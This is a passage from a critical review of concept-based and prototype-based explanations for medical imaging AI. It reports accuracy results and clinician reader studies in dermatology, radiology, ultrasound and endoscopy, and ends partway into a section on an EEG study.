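Huy and colleagues tested CSR on two chest X-ray datasets, TBX11K (for tuberculosis) and VinDr-CXR, and on ISIC skin images. The table gives F1 averaged over the diagnoses. The last column shows how often the peak of the most influential map fell inside the box around the tuberculosis.

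| Model | F1, TBX11K | F1, VinDr-CXR | F1, ISIC | Items per explanation, TBX11K | Peak inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | 0.886 | 0.501 | 0.455 | 14 | 55.1% |
| ProtoPNet, largest version | 0.941 | 0.414 | 0.385 | 3,000 | 8.8% |
| PIP-Net | 0.940 | 0.451 | 0.699 | 158 | 19.5% |
| CSR | 0.944 | 0.546 | 0.715 | 14 | 60.9% |
| CSR after a doctor removed prototypes | 0.940 | – | – | 14 | 79.5% |

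*(The ProtoPNet hit rate is not tied to a particular version. VinDr-CXR and ISIC used smaller ProtoPNets.)*

CSR was the most accurate model on all three datasets, though only by a small margin on TBX11K. Most of its localisation advantage over ProtoPNet seems to come from the concept labels, since the concept bottleneck model already reached 55.1%. The prototypes made a larger difference by giving a doctor something to inspect. Removing 14 of the 1,400 prototypes raised the hit rate by almost 19 points. F1 fell slightly, which Huy and colleagues take as a hint that the original model had gained some accuracy from shortcuts.

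CSR computes a tuberculosis diagnosis from 1,400 similarity scores but shows the doctor at most 14, so she can't add up the evidence herself. The 100 scores behind each concept could also leak a good deal of information.

An independent version of CSR localised far worse. Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) rebuilt it for TBX11K in *GRAPE*, and the peak fell inside the box 9.4% of the time, with an F1 of 0.728. This is not a direct replication, because they used three concepts instead of 14, one of the three had no positive examples, and the grid was a coarse 7 by 7. But it shows that the design alone does not ensure good localisation.

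Khanbayov and colleagues also blanked out pixels in order of importance on the map. For CSR, the probability of the predicted class stayed high, averaging 0.923 over the process. This result is not evidence that the maps are faithful, though the network may have stayed confident about any blanked image.

### Correcting a concept or a region

CSR allows corrections for a single patient, which an ordinary prototype-part network does not. If a doctor sees that the heart is normal, she can reject "enlarged heart", and CSR sets all 100 similarity scores for that concept to zero. She can't confirm a concept that CSR missed, because Huy and colleagues considered it too much work to choose suitable values for so many scores.

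A clinician can also draw boxes on the image to mark regions for CSR to use or ignore. CSR multiplies the similarity maps by 1 inside the regions to use, 0 inside the regions to ignore, and 0.2 elsewhere. Suppose a printed letter has a similarity of 0.9 to an opacity prototype and the real opacity has 0.5. The score is 0.9 at first, from the letter. If she draws a box around the opacity for CSR to use, the letter's similarity falls to 0.18 and the score becomes 0.5, from the opacity.

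The measured benefit was small. A medical student corrected TBX11K cases where the model's two most likely diagnoses had similar probabilities. F1 rose from 0.944 to 0.947 with the student's boxes, to 0.951 with rejected concepts, and to 0.949 with both. Using the dataset's own tuberculosis boxes also raised it to 0.949. The test involved one student and reported no uncertainty ranges, so these differences are weak evidence of what doctors would achieve.

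A correct box can also make an error worse, because it applies to every concept. If CSR wrongly matches the opacity to fluid, a box there gives that match more influence. Huy and colleagues advise rejecting the wrong concept as well.

In this situation, GRAPE warns the doctor if a concept other than the one she named has a clearly higher average similarity inside her box. In a simulation on TBX11K with deliberately wrong names, the warning caught 85.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16.4% of the correct boxes. Khanbayov and colleagues chose the warning's setting using the same images. On X-rays with 14 possible findings, it caught 92% of the errors but flagged 73% of the correct boxes, so a doctor would soon ignore it.

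### FunnyNodules: testing against a known rule

Nobody knows the exact rule that connects a real nodule's appearance to its malignancy, so *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) generates grey, nodule-like shapes from six concepts and computes the "diagnosis", a grade from 1 to 5, using a rule the researchers wrote. They trained Proto-Caps and HierViT on 1,800 of these images. HierViT, the network in *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (2025), also shows a prototype for each concept.

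The table shows how often the chosen prototype had the right concept value in 500 test images. The last row shows how often the networks got the diagnosis right when they computed it from the chosen prototypes. An answer within one point counts as right, except for internal structure, which is either present or absent.

| Test | Proto-Caps | HierViT |
|---|---|---|
| Roundness | 0.982 | 0.974 |
| Spiculation | 0.915 | 0.998 |
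| Edge sharpness | 0.945 | 0.880 |
| Size | 0.863 | 0.960 |
| Intensity | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Internal structure | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Diagnosis from prototypes | 0.988 | 0.977 |

The prototypes usually showed the right concept value, and they preserved nearly all the information needed for the diagnosis. But the networks computed the diagnosis from the prototypes' vectors, which can contain more information than the six values a doctor would read. Applying the known rule to those six values would be a stricter test, like the one Schmalwasser and colleagues used for concept bottleneck models.

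Changing one concept at a time revealed a more serious problem. In a nodule without internal structure, the rule adds two points for an oval shape and subtracts two for a round one, and it does the reverse when there is internal structure. The tested networks followed the rule only when there was no internal structure. Proto-Caps still got every test diagnosis right to within one point, so its accuracy didn't reveal the error. A doctor could agree with every prototype and not discover that the network had combined them wrongly.

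Gallée and colleagues also compared HierViT's attention maps with the true region for each concept. The maps followed the nodule's general outline but matched the specific regions poorly. The researchers illustrate this only with examples and don't report a score.

The dataset includes a Trust Index, P − A/P, where P is accuracy for the diagnosis and A is average accuracy for the concepts. A value near zero is supposed to mean that the two are balanced. But if both are 0.8, the index is −0.2, which wrongly suggests that the network has learned the concepts better than the diagnosis. The separate accuracies are more informative. With 500 training images, a concept bottleneck model got only 49.8% of diagnoses right, although its concept accuracy, calculated from the index, was about 86%. Proto-Caps got all the diagnoses right. The researchers had not tuned the models, so this is weak evidence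 that prototypes help when data are scarce.

Gallée and colleagues acknowledge that tests on synthetic nodules cannot show how these networks would perform on patients. In the synthetic data, the six concepts fully determine the diagnosis, whereas a real list of concepts may omit something important. The concept values are also exact, while radiologists disagree about whether a margin is spiculated. The test compares the prototype's recorded value with the true one, so it does not show whether a radiologist would see the likeness.

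### What the combination fixes and what it costs

Combining the two designs labels each prototype with a finding, so doctors don't have to guess what it represents, and gives each concept score visible examples that they can reject. The label does not show that the network compared the named feature. As with a concept score, a "spiculation" match could reflect something that usually accompanies spiculation, such as size, and the label might make a radiologist less likely to suspect this. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée et al. (2024) tested how radiologists responded when Proto-Caps gave a wrong rating, and a later section describes the results.

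A stricter design can close some of these gaps. The model in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) cuts an image into parts, matches each part to prototypes, and reads the concepts from a table that lists each prototype's picture beside its concepts. A person can correct the table or delete a row. The diagnosis uses only yes-or-no concept values, which limits leakage, and the model masks everything outside a part so that those pixels can't affect its match. The method needs concept labels and a reliable way to find the parts. It is a general design and has not yet been shown to work on medical images.

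The combined designs need concept labels, which prototype-part networks do not, though results from Proto-Caps suggest that labelling a small sample may be enough. Their explanations also take longer to read. With Proto-Caps, the radiologist compares eight pairs of nodules instead of reading eight numbers, and with CSR she compares up to 14 pairs of highlighted regions. Someone also has to inspect CSR's 1,400 prototypes before the hospital uses it, far more than in the medical versions of PIP-Net. That one-off inspection may be the best use of the prototypes, since it produced a far larger improvement than any correction to an individual case.

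## Do concept explanations help clinicians diagnose?

When clinicians see a model's prediction together with an explanation, any improvement in their diagnoses may come from the prediction alone. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare clinicians who see only the prediction with clinicians who see the same prediction and its explanation. They also have to measure diagnostic accuracy, because a doctor can rate an explanation as useful, feel surer of her diagnosis or finish sooner without being right more often.

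The table lists five systems whose concept explanations researchers have shown to clinicians. Only the melanoma study compared predictions with and without explanations.

| System | Clinicians | Does the output depend only on the concepts? | Comparison | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 116, nearly all dermatologists | Yes | No AI, prediction only, prediction with explanation | Accuracy, confidence, trust |
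| Prostate MRI | Readers including nonexperts | Not established, since the concepts justify the classification | With and without the whole system | Confidence, speed, accuracy |
| Fetal ultrasound | 46 from six hospitals | Yes, but the output is image quality, not a disease | None | Ratings |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | One radiologist | Yes | Six explanation methods | Ratings |
| Gastrointestinal images | Five gastroenterologists | No, the concepts describe a finished network | Several explanation methods | Opinions |

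The third column matters because results for one kind of system may not apply to another. If the diagnosis does not depend on the concepts, as with MedCBR, it can be correct even when the concepts are wrong.

### Melanoma: predictions with and without explanations

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that detects signs dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots near a mole's edge. If it detects at least two signs of melanoma, it diagnoses melanoma; otherwise, it diagnoses a naevus. This makes it a concept bottleneck model with a counting rule instead of learned weights. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on naevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

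Fourteen dermatologists labelled the signs in 3,611 images. They already knew each diagnosis and had to explain it, so their labels may partly repeat the diagnosis. The clearest example is "melanoma simulator", a label for a naevus that looks like a melanoma. Nobody can confirm that label from the image alone, because it applies only if the lesion is already known to be a naevus. One dermatologist chose it for most of the naevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for a naevus.

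In the reader study, 116 clinicians each diagnosed 15 images of 14 different moles, with one mole shown twice. Half of the 14 moles were melanomas. The clinicians first diagnosed the images without the system and marked the signs they saw. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the system's prediction. At least two weeks after that, they diagnosed them again with the prediction, the names of the detected signs, outlines around those signs, and a note on whether the evidence was strong.

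| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | – | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Average trust in the system, from 1 to 10 | – | 6.72 | 6.95 |

*(The confidence and trust averages combine the separate figures that Chanda and colleagues give for certain and uncertain predictions.)*

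The prediction raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The explanation added another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. One changed answer moves a clinician's score by about seven points, so many of these changes are probably noise. A small average benefit is still possible. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a three-stage study of prototype explanations, found a similar pattern, which the next section describes.

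Even with explanations, the clinicians were less accurate than the system, so a good explanation could have helped by showing them when the system was right. Agreement with the system rose by 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 4.2). It also rose by 4.8 points when the system was wrong, though that interval (−1.2 to 10.9) includes zero. These results therefore don't show that explanations made clinicians more selective about which predictions to follow. A later section returns to this question, including how radiologists responded to errors by Proto-Caps.

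#### A smaller rise in trust than the headline suggests

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased trust by 17.52% (95% confidence interval 13.74% to 21.6%) and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% (9.06% to 15.74%). The average scores in the table each rose by only about 3.5%, or roughly a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

The larger figures seem to come from averaging the percentage changes for each image, which exaggerates gains. If one trust score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, average trust stays at 3, but the average percentage change is +25%. The increases were statistically clear, but so small that a clinician would hardly notice them.

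Trust was much more strongly related to whether clinicians agreed with the system than to whether they saw explanations. Across the two phases with AI, average trust was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed, a gap more than ten times the rise that followed the explanations. People tend to trust a prediction that matches their own opinion, so a high trust score is weak evidence that the explanation was good.

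The clinicians also didn't lower their trust when the system showed weaker evidence. In the explanation phase, trust averaged 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly lower for uncertain predictions (7.69 compared with 7.82). Ideally, users would rely less on uncertain predictions, but these ratings show little sign of that.

The order of the phases weakens all of these comparisons. The clinicians all saw the explanations last, when they were diagnosing the same moles for the third time and seeing the same predictions for the second. Familiarity alone might have made them more confident and trusting. Having half of the clinicians repeat the prediction-only phase would have tested this. The explanation also combined named signs, outlines and a statement of certainty, so we can't tell from the study which of them had an effect,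 as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Dermatologists disagree about the signs

The clinicians had marked signs in the first phase, so the researchers could compare the clinicians' reasons with the system's. They scored the overlap by doubling the number of shared signs and dividing by the total number of signs on the two lists. If a dermatologist lists grey patterns and white lines, and the system lists grey patterns and black dots, the score is 2 × 1 / 4, or 0.5.

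The average overlap was 0.27 between clinicians and the system, and 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment. The system agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both comparisons, with median overlaps close to zero. This low agreement makes it harder to check a concept in a single case.

The clinicians' and the system's reasons overlapped more when both diagnosed melanoma, at 0.46. In those cases, clinicians trusted the system a little more when it gave reasons like their own (a correlation of 0.23). For naevi, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10. The researchers suspect this was due to the explanation "melanoma simulator", which many participants did not accept.

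Experience may also affect who benefits. Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from the explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the prediction alone, and their accuracy dropped the most when explanations were added. The name of a line pattern may confuse someone who does not know what the pattern implies. But the correlation is weak and the study found no clear overall effect, so the result would need confirming before a hospital used it to decide which doctors should see explanations.

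### Prostate MRI: faster and more confident readers

Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues report the clearest gain in speed in *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (2023). Their system finds and classifies suspicious areas in prostate scans, and explains each classification in words and pictures using features from PI-RADS, the standard reporting system for prostate MRI. PI-RADS scores lesions from 1 to 5. A score of 3 is ambiguous, and radiologists often disagree about which lesions should receive it.

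The researchers used scans from 1,224 men with 3,260 lesions, all with a tissue diagnosis. The system detected clinically significant cancer with an AUROC of 0.89 on their own data and 0.87 on an external dataset. It found 93% of these cancers, with an average of one false alarm per patient.

When nonexperts used the system to assess PI-RADS 3 lesions, their confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.1 on a five-point scale and their reading time fell by 58 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also reported that their accuracy rose by 18% and their sensitivity by 38%. Those would be large improvements, but the publication gives no uncertainty range for either.

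The study compared reading with the whole system to reading without it, so all of the gains could have come from the detections and classifications rather than the explanations. *AI-assisted vs unassisted identification of prostate cancer* also found that AI assistance improved diagnosis, especially for nonexperts. But *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI* found no significant improvement in accuracy at any level of experience. At a cut-off of PI-RADS 3, sensitivity was 0.87 with AI and 0.89 without it. The value of AI support for prostate MRI therefore seems to vary between studies, so it is risky to credit one system's success to its explanations.

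Experts confirmed 1,080 of 1,352 explanations, or 80%. A reader who saves 58 seconds by accepting the listed features without checking them would accept a wrong explanation about one time in five. The researchers suggest that the visual feedback could help readers spot obvious misclassifications. Testing this would require comparing readers with and without explanations on cases the system got wrong.

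A wrong feature also need not have affected the classification, since Hamm and colleagues describe the features only as a justification for it.

### Fetal ultrasound: useful, according to the users

Clinicians can also use concept explanations to take better images. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model to assess whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring a fetus's head, abdomen or thigh bone. Poor images lead to inaccurate estimates of birth weight.

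The model first outlines the anatomy in the image. It then uses the outlines to compute properties such as symmetry, how much of the image the structure fills, and whether the person scanning could place the measuring points correctly. A small network uses only those properties to decide which part of the body the image shows and whether the image meets the standard for measurement. If the explanation shows poor symmetry, the person scanning can adjust the probe and try again.

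The researchers showed 12 images to 46 clinicians and asked whether the outlines and the explanations were useful. The table gives the share of "useful" votes.

| Clinicians | Outlines | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (14) | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| Obstetricians (18) | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Trainees (14) | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| All (46) | 72.4% | 75.0% |

Obstetricians were the most likely to find the model's outlines useful, but experts rated its explanations slightly higher than obstetricians did. Bashir and colleagues' statement that obstetricians were the most likely to find the model useful is therefore true only of the outlines. Trainees gave the explanations the lowest ratings, although they seem to have the most to learn from them. Participants also found the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when the person scanning needs advice. The researchers caution that ratings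 may not show who benefits. The participants were volunteers, which may have made the ratings more favourable.

The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone take better images, and no group saw the model's prediction without the explanations. Clinicians also could not change a concept, so the study did not test the main practical advantage of a concept bottleneck model.

In a separate part of the study, the model chose the best frames from 100 recorded scans, and 36 experts compared them with the frames chosen by the clinicians who did the scans, without knowing which was which. The experts preferred the model's frame in 22.8% of votes and the clinician's in 24.5%, and rated the two equal in 52.6%. For the thigh bone, 63% of the clinicians' frames met the measurement standard, compared with 55% of the model's. This shows that the model is fairly good at recognising a usable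 image, but the comparison did not test whether its explanations improve a clinician's work.

The model's overall accuracy of 96.3% is also an incomplete measure, because the test included images of unrelated body parts, which the model identified perfectly. When it classified a head image as meeting the standard, it was right only 57% of the time, so someone who trusted the result might stop scanning too early. Two experts agreed with the explanations in 74.2% of cases, so about a quarter of the advice was also questionable.

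### What a rating can and cannot establish

*Evaluating Explainability* proposes a framework for testing explanations in medical imaging. Researchers can use existing data to check whether explanations are consistent, plausible and faithful, but testing whether explanations are useful requires people to perform the actual task with them. By that standard, the fetal ultrasound ratings show that clinicians liked the explanations, but not that the explanations were useful.

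The same applies to Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan's *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025). They worked with radiologists to choose phrases that describe signs of lung disease, and software extracted those phrases from the reports accompanying a large public set of chest X-rays. Their model, XpertXAI, is a true concept bottleneck model that uses these phrases as its concepts to identify lung cancer, four other conditions or a healthy chest.

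A radiologist with more than ten years of experience then scored explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, on a scale from 0 ("fully irrelevant") to 3 ("fully relevant"). The explanations came from XpertXAI, three heatmap methods, a language model that writes reports, and another concept bottleneck model that had learned its concepts from reports without expert guidance. The heatmaps mostly scored 0, and the radiologist noted that they often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. The unguided concept model often scored 2 or 3 on X-rays with cancer but sometimes listed irrelevant findings. Rafferty and colleagues report that the radiologist found XpertXAI's explanations the most accurate and the closest to expert reasoning.

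This comparison favours XpertXAI in several ways. Radiologists chose its vocabulary, so its explanations use terms a radiologist would consider relevant. The heatmaps explained a different network, so a low score could reflect what that network relied on as well as the method that drew the map. On a healthy X-ray, a heatmap has nothing abnormal to mark, but a list of concepts can indicate that there are no findings. The comparison also relies on one radiologist's opinion, so we can't tell how much others would agree.

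The comparison with written reports is more informative about how guided and unguided concepts differ. Of the concepts that XpertXAI listed, 77% appeared in the radiology report, compared with 59% for the unguided model. XpertXAI recovered 88% of the concepts in the reports, and the unguided model recovered a similar 85%. Expert guidance seems to reduce the number of irrelevant findings that a radiologist has to dismiss, but relevance scores cannot show whether this helps her diagnose more cancers correctly.

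Explanations that sound medical need particular care, because the language model's answers depended on how the question was phrased. It usually answered correctly when asked whether anything on a healthy X-ray suggested lung cancer, but often described abnormalities that were not there when asked which features suggested it. A doctor who phrased her question around a suspicion could receive false support for it.

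### Gastrointestinal images: concepts added afterwards

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, asked five gastroenterologists about explanations of an already trained network that classified images of the digestive tract as "normal" or "abnormal". Its accuracy was 95.3% on held-out images and 88.0% on images from other collections. All five doctors were experienced in endoscopy and knew something about machine learning.

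One of the methods, TCAV, measures how much a concept matters to the network across a group of images, but it can't explain an individual patient's image. The user defines the concept by choosing example pictures. Another method, Concept Relevance Propagation, looks for concepts the network has learned by itself and draws a separate heatmap for each. The researchers also showed ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps and displays that grouped similar predictions around typical images.

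The five doctors disagreed about which explanations they wanted. Three were positive about Grad-CAM, three about TCAV, and only two about the concept heatmaps, which some considered too complicated for clinical use. Most wanted a single, simple explanation, but one preferred a combination of methods and another wanted no explanations during a procedure. With so few participants, their reasons matter more than the counts. One doctor pointed out that a model may correctly use details that a doctor would not, so an accurate explanation could make her distrust a correct prediction.

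The TCAV result also shows how little a concept can add. In that test, the concept "polyp" mattered for every set of abnormal images and for none of the normal ones. But every abnormal image contained a polyp and no normal image did, so the concept was practically another name for the diagnosis. A gastroenterologist would learn more from concepts that describe the polyp's surface, which the study suggests as a next step.

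Storås and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy, confidence or speed. They conclude that the explanations do not yet meet the needs of clinical practice but can help developers. For example, the display of typical images showed that the network had learned to associate normal images with a small green picture that the endoscope's position tracker adds to the screen. Developers could remove this shortcut before any doctor used the system.

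## Do prototype explanations help clinicians diagnose?

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested how prototype explanations affect clinicians' estimates of fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Ten clinicians assessed the same 65 images in three stages, first on their own, then with a network's prediction, and then with both the prediction and its prototypes. As in the melanoma study, comparing the last two stages shows what the explanation adds to the prediction.

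Nine of the ten participants were sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and the tenth was a doctor training in obstetrics. Seven of them scanned pregnant women every day. They waited at least 24 hours between stages.

### Dating a pregnancy with prototypes

The network is a ProtoPNet that predicts fetal age as one of 13 ranges, most of them about two weeks wide, such as 28 to 30 weeks. Fetuses of neighbouring ages look alike, so the researchers let each prototype count towards several ranges. They also removed the weaker connections in the last layer, which left 34 prototypes.

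Thirty-four prototypes would still be too many to show, so the clinicians saw the four that contributed most to the predicted range, with the matching regions highlighted. According to the study's supplement, these four accounted for 78.5% of the score on average. The rest came from prototypes the clinicians did not see.

Seeing the prediction reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7 (p = 0.008). Adding the prototypes reduced it further to 14.3, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The prediction alone accounts for about 85% of the total improvement, much as it did for melanoma. The network's average error on these images was 9.4 days, so a clinician who copied its predictions would have done better than the average participant in any stage.

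Nicolson and colleagues calculated these p-values as if different people had taken part in each stage. A more sensitive test uses their figures for each clinician to compare that person's errors with and without the prototypes. On average, error fell by 1.4 days with the prototypes, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but for this group and task it is unlikely to be as large as the 7.8-day improvement from the prediction.

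#### Did prototypes help some clinicians and hinder others?

When they saw the prototypes, six clinicians reduced their error, by up to 7.1 days, and four increased it, by up to 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the effect of explanations varies between clinicians and that an average can hide this. But nobody repeated the prediction-only stage, so we can't tell how much each person's error would have changed without the prototypes.

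For two clinicians, the change in error accompanied a clear change in how often they agreed with the network. One gave an answer inside the network's predicted range for 49% of the images before seeing prototypes and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The other went from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The second clinician lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations and chose not to reveal its predictions. The prototypes may well have done harm here by putting the clinician off good predictions rather than by suggesting a wrong age.

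Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues think this suggests that people could tell whether the explanations were helping them. However, they tested 47 possible predictors on ten people, and about two would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Three reached it, and all were opinions about the explanations that the clinicians gave after the last stage. Age, experience and earlier attitudes to AI did not clearly predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not use these results to choose who should see prototypes.

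### Measuring reliance

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far the clinicians relied on the network. One measure, the weight of advice, is the share of the distance to the model's estimate that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A value of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the model's. The researchers leave out images where the first estimate was within a week of the model's, because the predicted ranges are two weeks wide.

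The weight of advice does not show whether a clinician was right to follow the model, so the researchers define appropriate reliance by comparing the model's error with the clinician's error when working alone. Reliance is appropriate if she moves towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own, and does not do so otherwise.

Suppose a sonographer's first estimate is 26 weeks. The table shows how the two measures would treat five possible cases.

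| True age | Model's estimate | Her second estimate | Weight of advice | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks | 29 weeks | 28 weeks | 0.67 | Appropriate |
| 30 weeks | 29 weeks | 26 weeks | 0 | Under-reliance |
| 25 weeks | 29 weeks | 26 weeks | 0 | Appropriate |
| 25 weeks | 29 weeks | 28 weeks | 0.67 | Over-reliance |
| 28 weeks | 31 weeks | 28 weeks | 0.40 | Over-reliance |

The last row counts as over-reliance even though the sonographer moves part of the way towards the model's estimate and arrives at exactly the right age, because the model's error of three weeks was larger than her original error of two. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. How far she moves doesn't affect the classification either, so shifting by a day counts the same as adopting the model's answer.

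These are the results for the ten clinicians.

| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers inside the predicted range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
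| Time per image | – | 17.2 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

The prototypes did not clearly change any of the three measures of reliance. Even a clear rise in appropriate reliance would have been hard to interpret, because the network was much more accurate than the clinicians. A clinician who always moved towards its estimate would probably have scored well without looking at the prototypes. In the final stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, which suggests that the clinicians' main mistake was ignoring good advice. The next section covers whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

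Trust ratings fell slightly with explanations, although Nicolson and colleagues had expected them to rise. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10 (p = 0.084), but neither change was statistically significant. Confidence rose (p = 0.014), but by only 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

Clinicians who found the prototypes helpful gave fewer mid-range confidence scores and more high and low ones. The researchers suggest that these clinicians were using the explanations to judge when to be confident. That is possible, but showing it would require checking whether the clinicians' confident estimates were more accurate.

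After the study, the clinicians were less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning to date pregnancies in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.30 to 3.50 (p = 0.046). They gave these ratings before the first stage and after the last, so the explanations may not have caused the drop.

#### How much the study can settle

As in the melanoma study, all the clinicians saw the explanations in the last stage, which in this study may have come only a day after the previous one. Practice and memory would normally improve results in the last stage, so the fixed order is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from the explanations, though boredom could have made those results worse.

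The unfamiliar task is a bigger limitation. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and Nicolson and colleagues note that nobody is trained to do it by eye. This made the model's prediction unusually valuable, and the best strategy was to accept it. A radiologist who reads mammograms about as well as the network has a harder decision, because she has to work out which of them is right when they disagree. An explanation might matter more there, but this study didn't test that.

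### Radiologists' ratings of prototypes

For breast and brain scans, researchers have mostly asked radiologists to rate prototypes instead of testing whether prototypes improve their diagnoses. Ratings can still show whether a specialist recognises what the network presents as evidence.

Berti and colleagues had two experienced radiologists rate the ProtoPNet they built for breast tomosynthesis on scales from 1 to 5. Each radiologist first scored ten prototypes for clinical relevance. They then scored how much they agreed that the patch and prototype were similar in 22 matches. They also scored how much they trusted 22 classifications after seeing the five best-matching prototypes.

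| What they rated | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benign prototypes | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Five malignant prototypes | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 22 matches | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.85 |
| 22 classifications with explanations | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.55 |

Both radiologists found the benign prototypes more acceptable than the malignant ones. The second radiologist rated no malignant prototype 3 or higher, the researchers' threshold for acceptable relevance. That is a poor result for a network meant to explain why a lesion might be cancer. One radiologist said parts of the explanations did not fit the signs radiologists learn to look for, and suggested that the computer might process shades of grey differently.

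Rating prototypes and matches separately was useful, because a textbook example of a cancer can still be a bad match for the lesion on the screen. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototype networks to electrical recordings of the heart, makes the same distinction in its questions to raters. The trust scores are less informative. The network misclassified roughly three lesions in ten, so some distrust was deserved. Comparing the radiologists' trust in correct and incorrect classifications would have shown whether the prototypes helped them tell the two apart.

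An earlier study by an overlapping group found the opposite preference. In *On the applicability of prototypical part learning in medical images*, Carloni, Berti and colleagues (2023) trained a ProtoPNet on ordinary mammograms and had one experienced radiologist assess it. The radiologist found the explanations very intuitive and was highly satisfied with them. Carloni later explained that this applied to malignant masses, whose explanations were highly plausible, but not to benign ones. He added that radiologists also tend to find malignant masses easier to recognise.

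Each study had at most two raters, and the tomosynthesis ratings covered only ten prototypes, so the disagreement may reflect those particular networks more than benign and malignant lesions in general. Given the disagreement, though, a hospital shouldn't assume that either kind of prototype will make sense to its radiologists.

#### Prototypes of Alzheimer's disease

The ratings were better for brain scans. In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) adapted PIP-Net to three-dimensional MRI scans and trained it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. They trained five versions on different splits of 550 scans. Two radiologists rated all 35 prototypes on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted an average of 3.5 or more as acceptable.

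The two radiologists judged that 70% of the prototypes lay in parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease typically affects. They found that about 90% showed the right kind of pattern, meaning something abnormal if the prototype counted towards the disease and nothing abnormal if it counted towards normal cognition. For about 90%, they also judged that the network had drawn the right conclusion from the region. Their ratings agreed well.

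Prototypes for normal cognition were weakest on location. Only 54% lay in a relevant region, compared with 87% of those for Alzheimer's disease. De Santi and colleagues suspect this happens because training forces the network to find evidence for every class, even one defined by the absence of disease. Earlier prototypes for "no fracture" had the same problem.

While rating the prototypes, both radiologists also noticed that one for normal cognition showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. This was probably a mistake, since enlarged ventricles can be a sign of Alzheimer's disease. Two prototypes for the disease showed little or nothing abnormal. These might also be mistakes, or they might reflect a pattern that people can't see. When the researchers switched off the prototypes whose patterns didn't fit their category, average balanced accuracy stayed at 82%. Specialist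 ratings can therefore help developers remove faulty prototypes with little effort.

But the radiologists rated each prototype in the training scan where it appeared most strongly, so they might give lower ratings to the weaker matches that a doctor would see in a new patient's scan.

### EEG recordings: a large gain with an unclear cause

The largest improvement in accuracy comes from a study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The results may not carry over to scans or photographs, because an EEG is a set of traces over time and the study's network compares whole 50-second recordings rather than parts of them.

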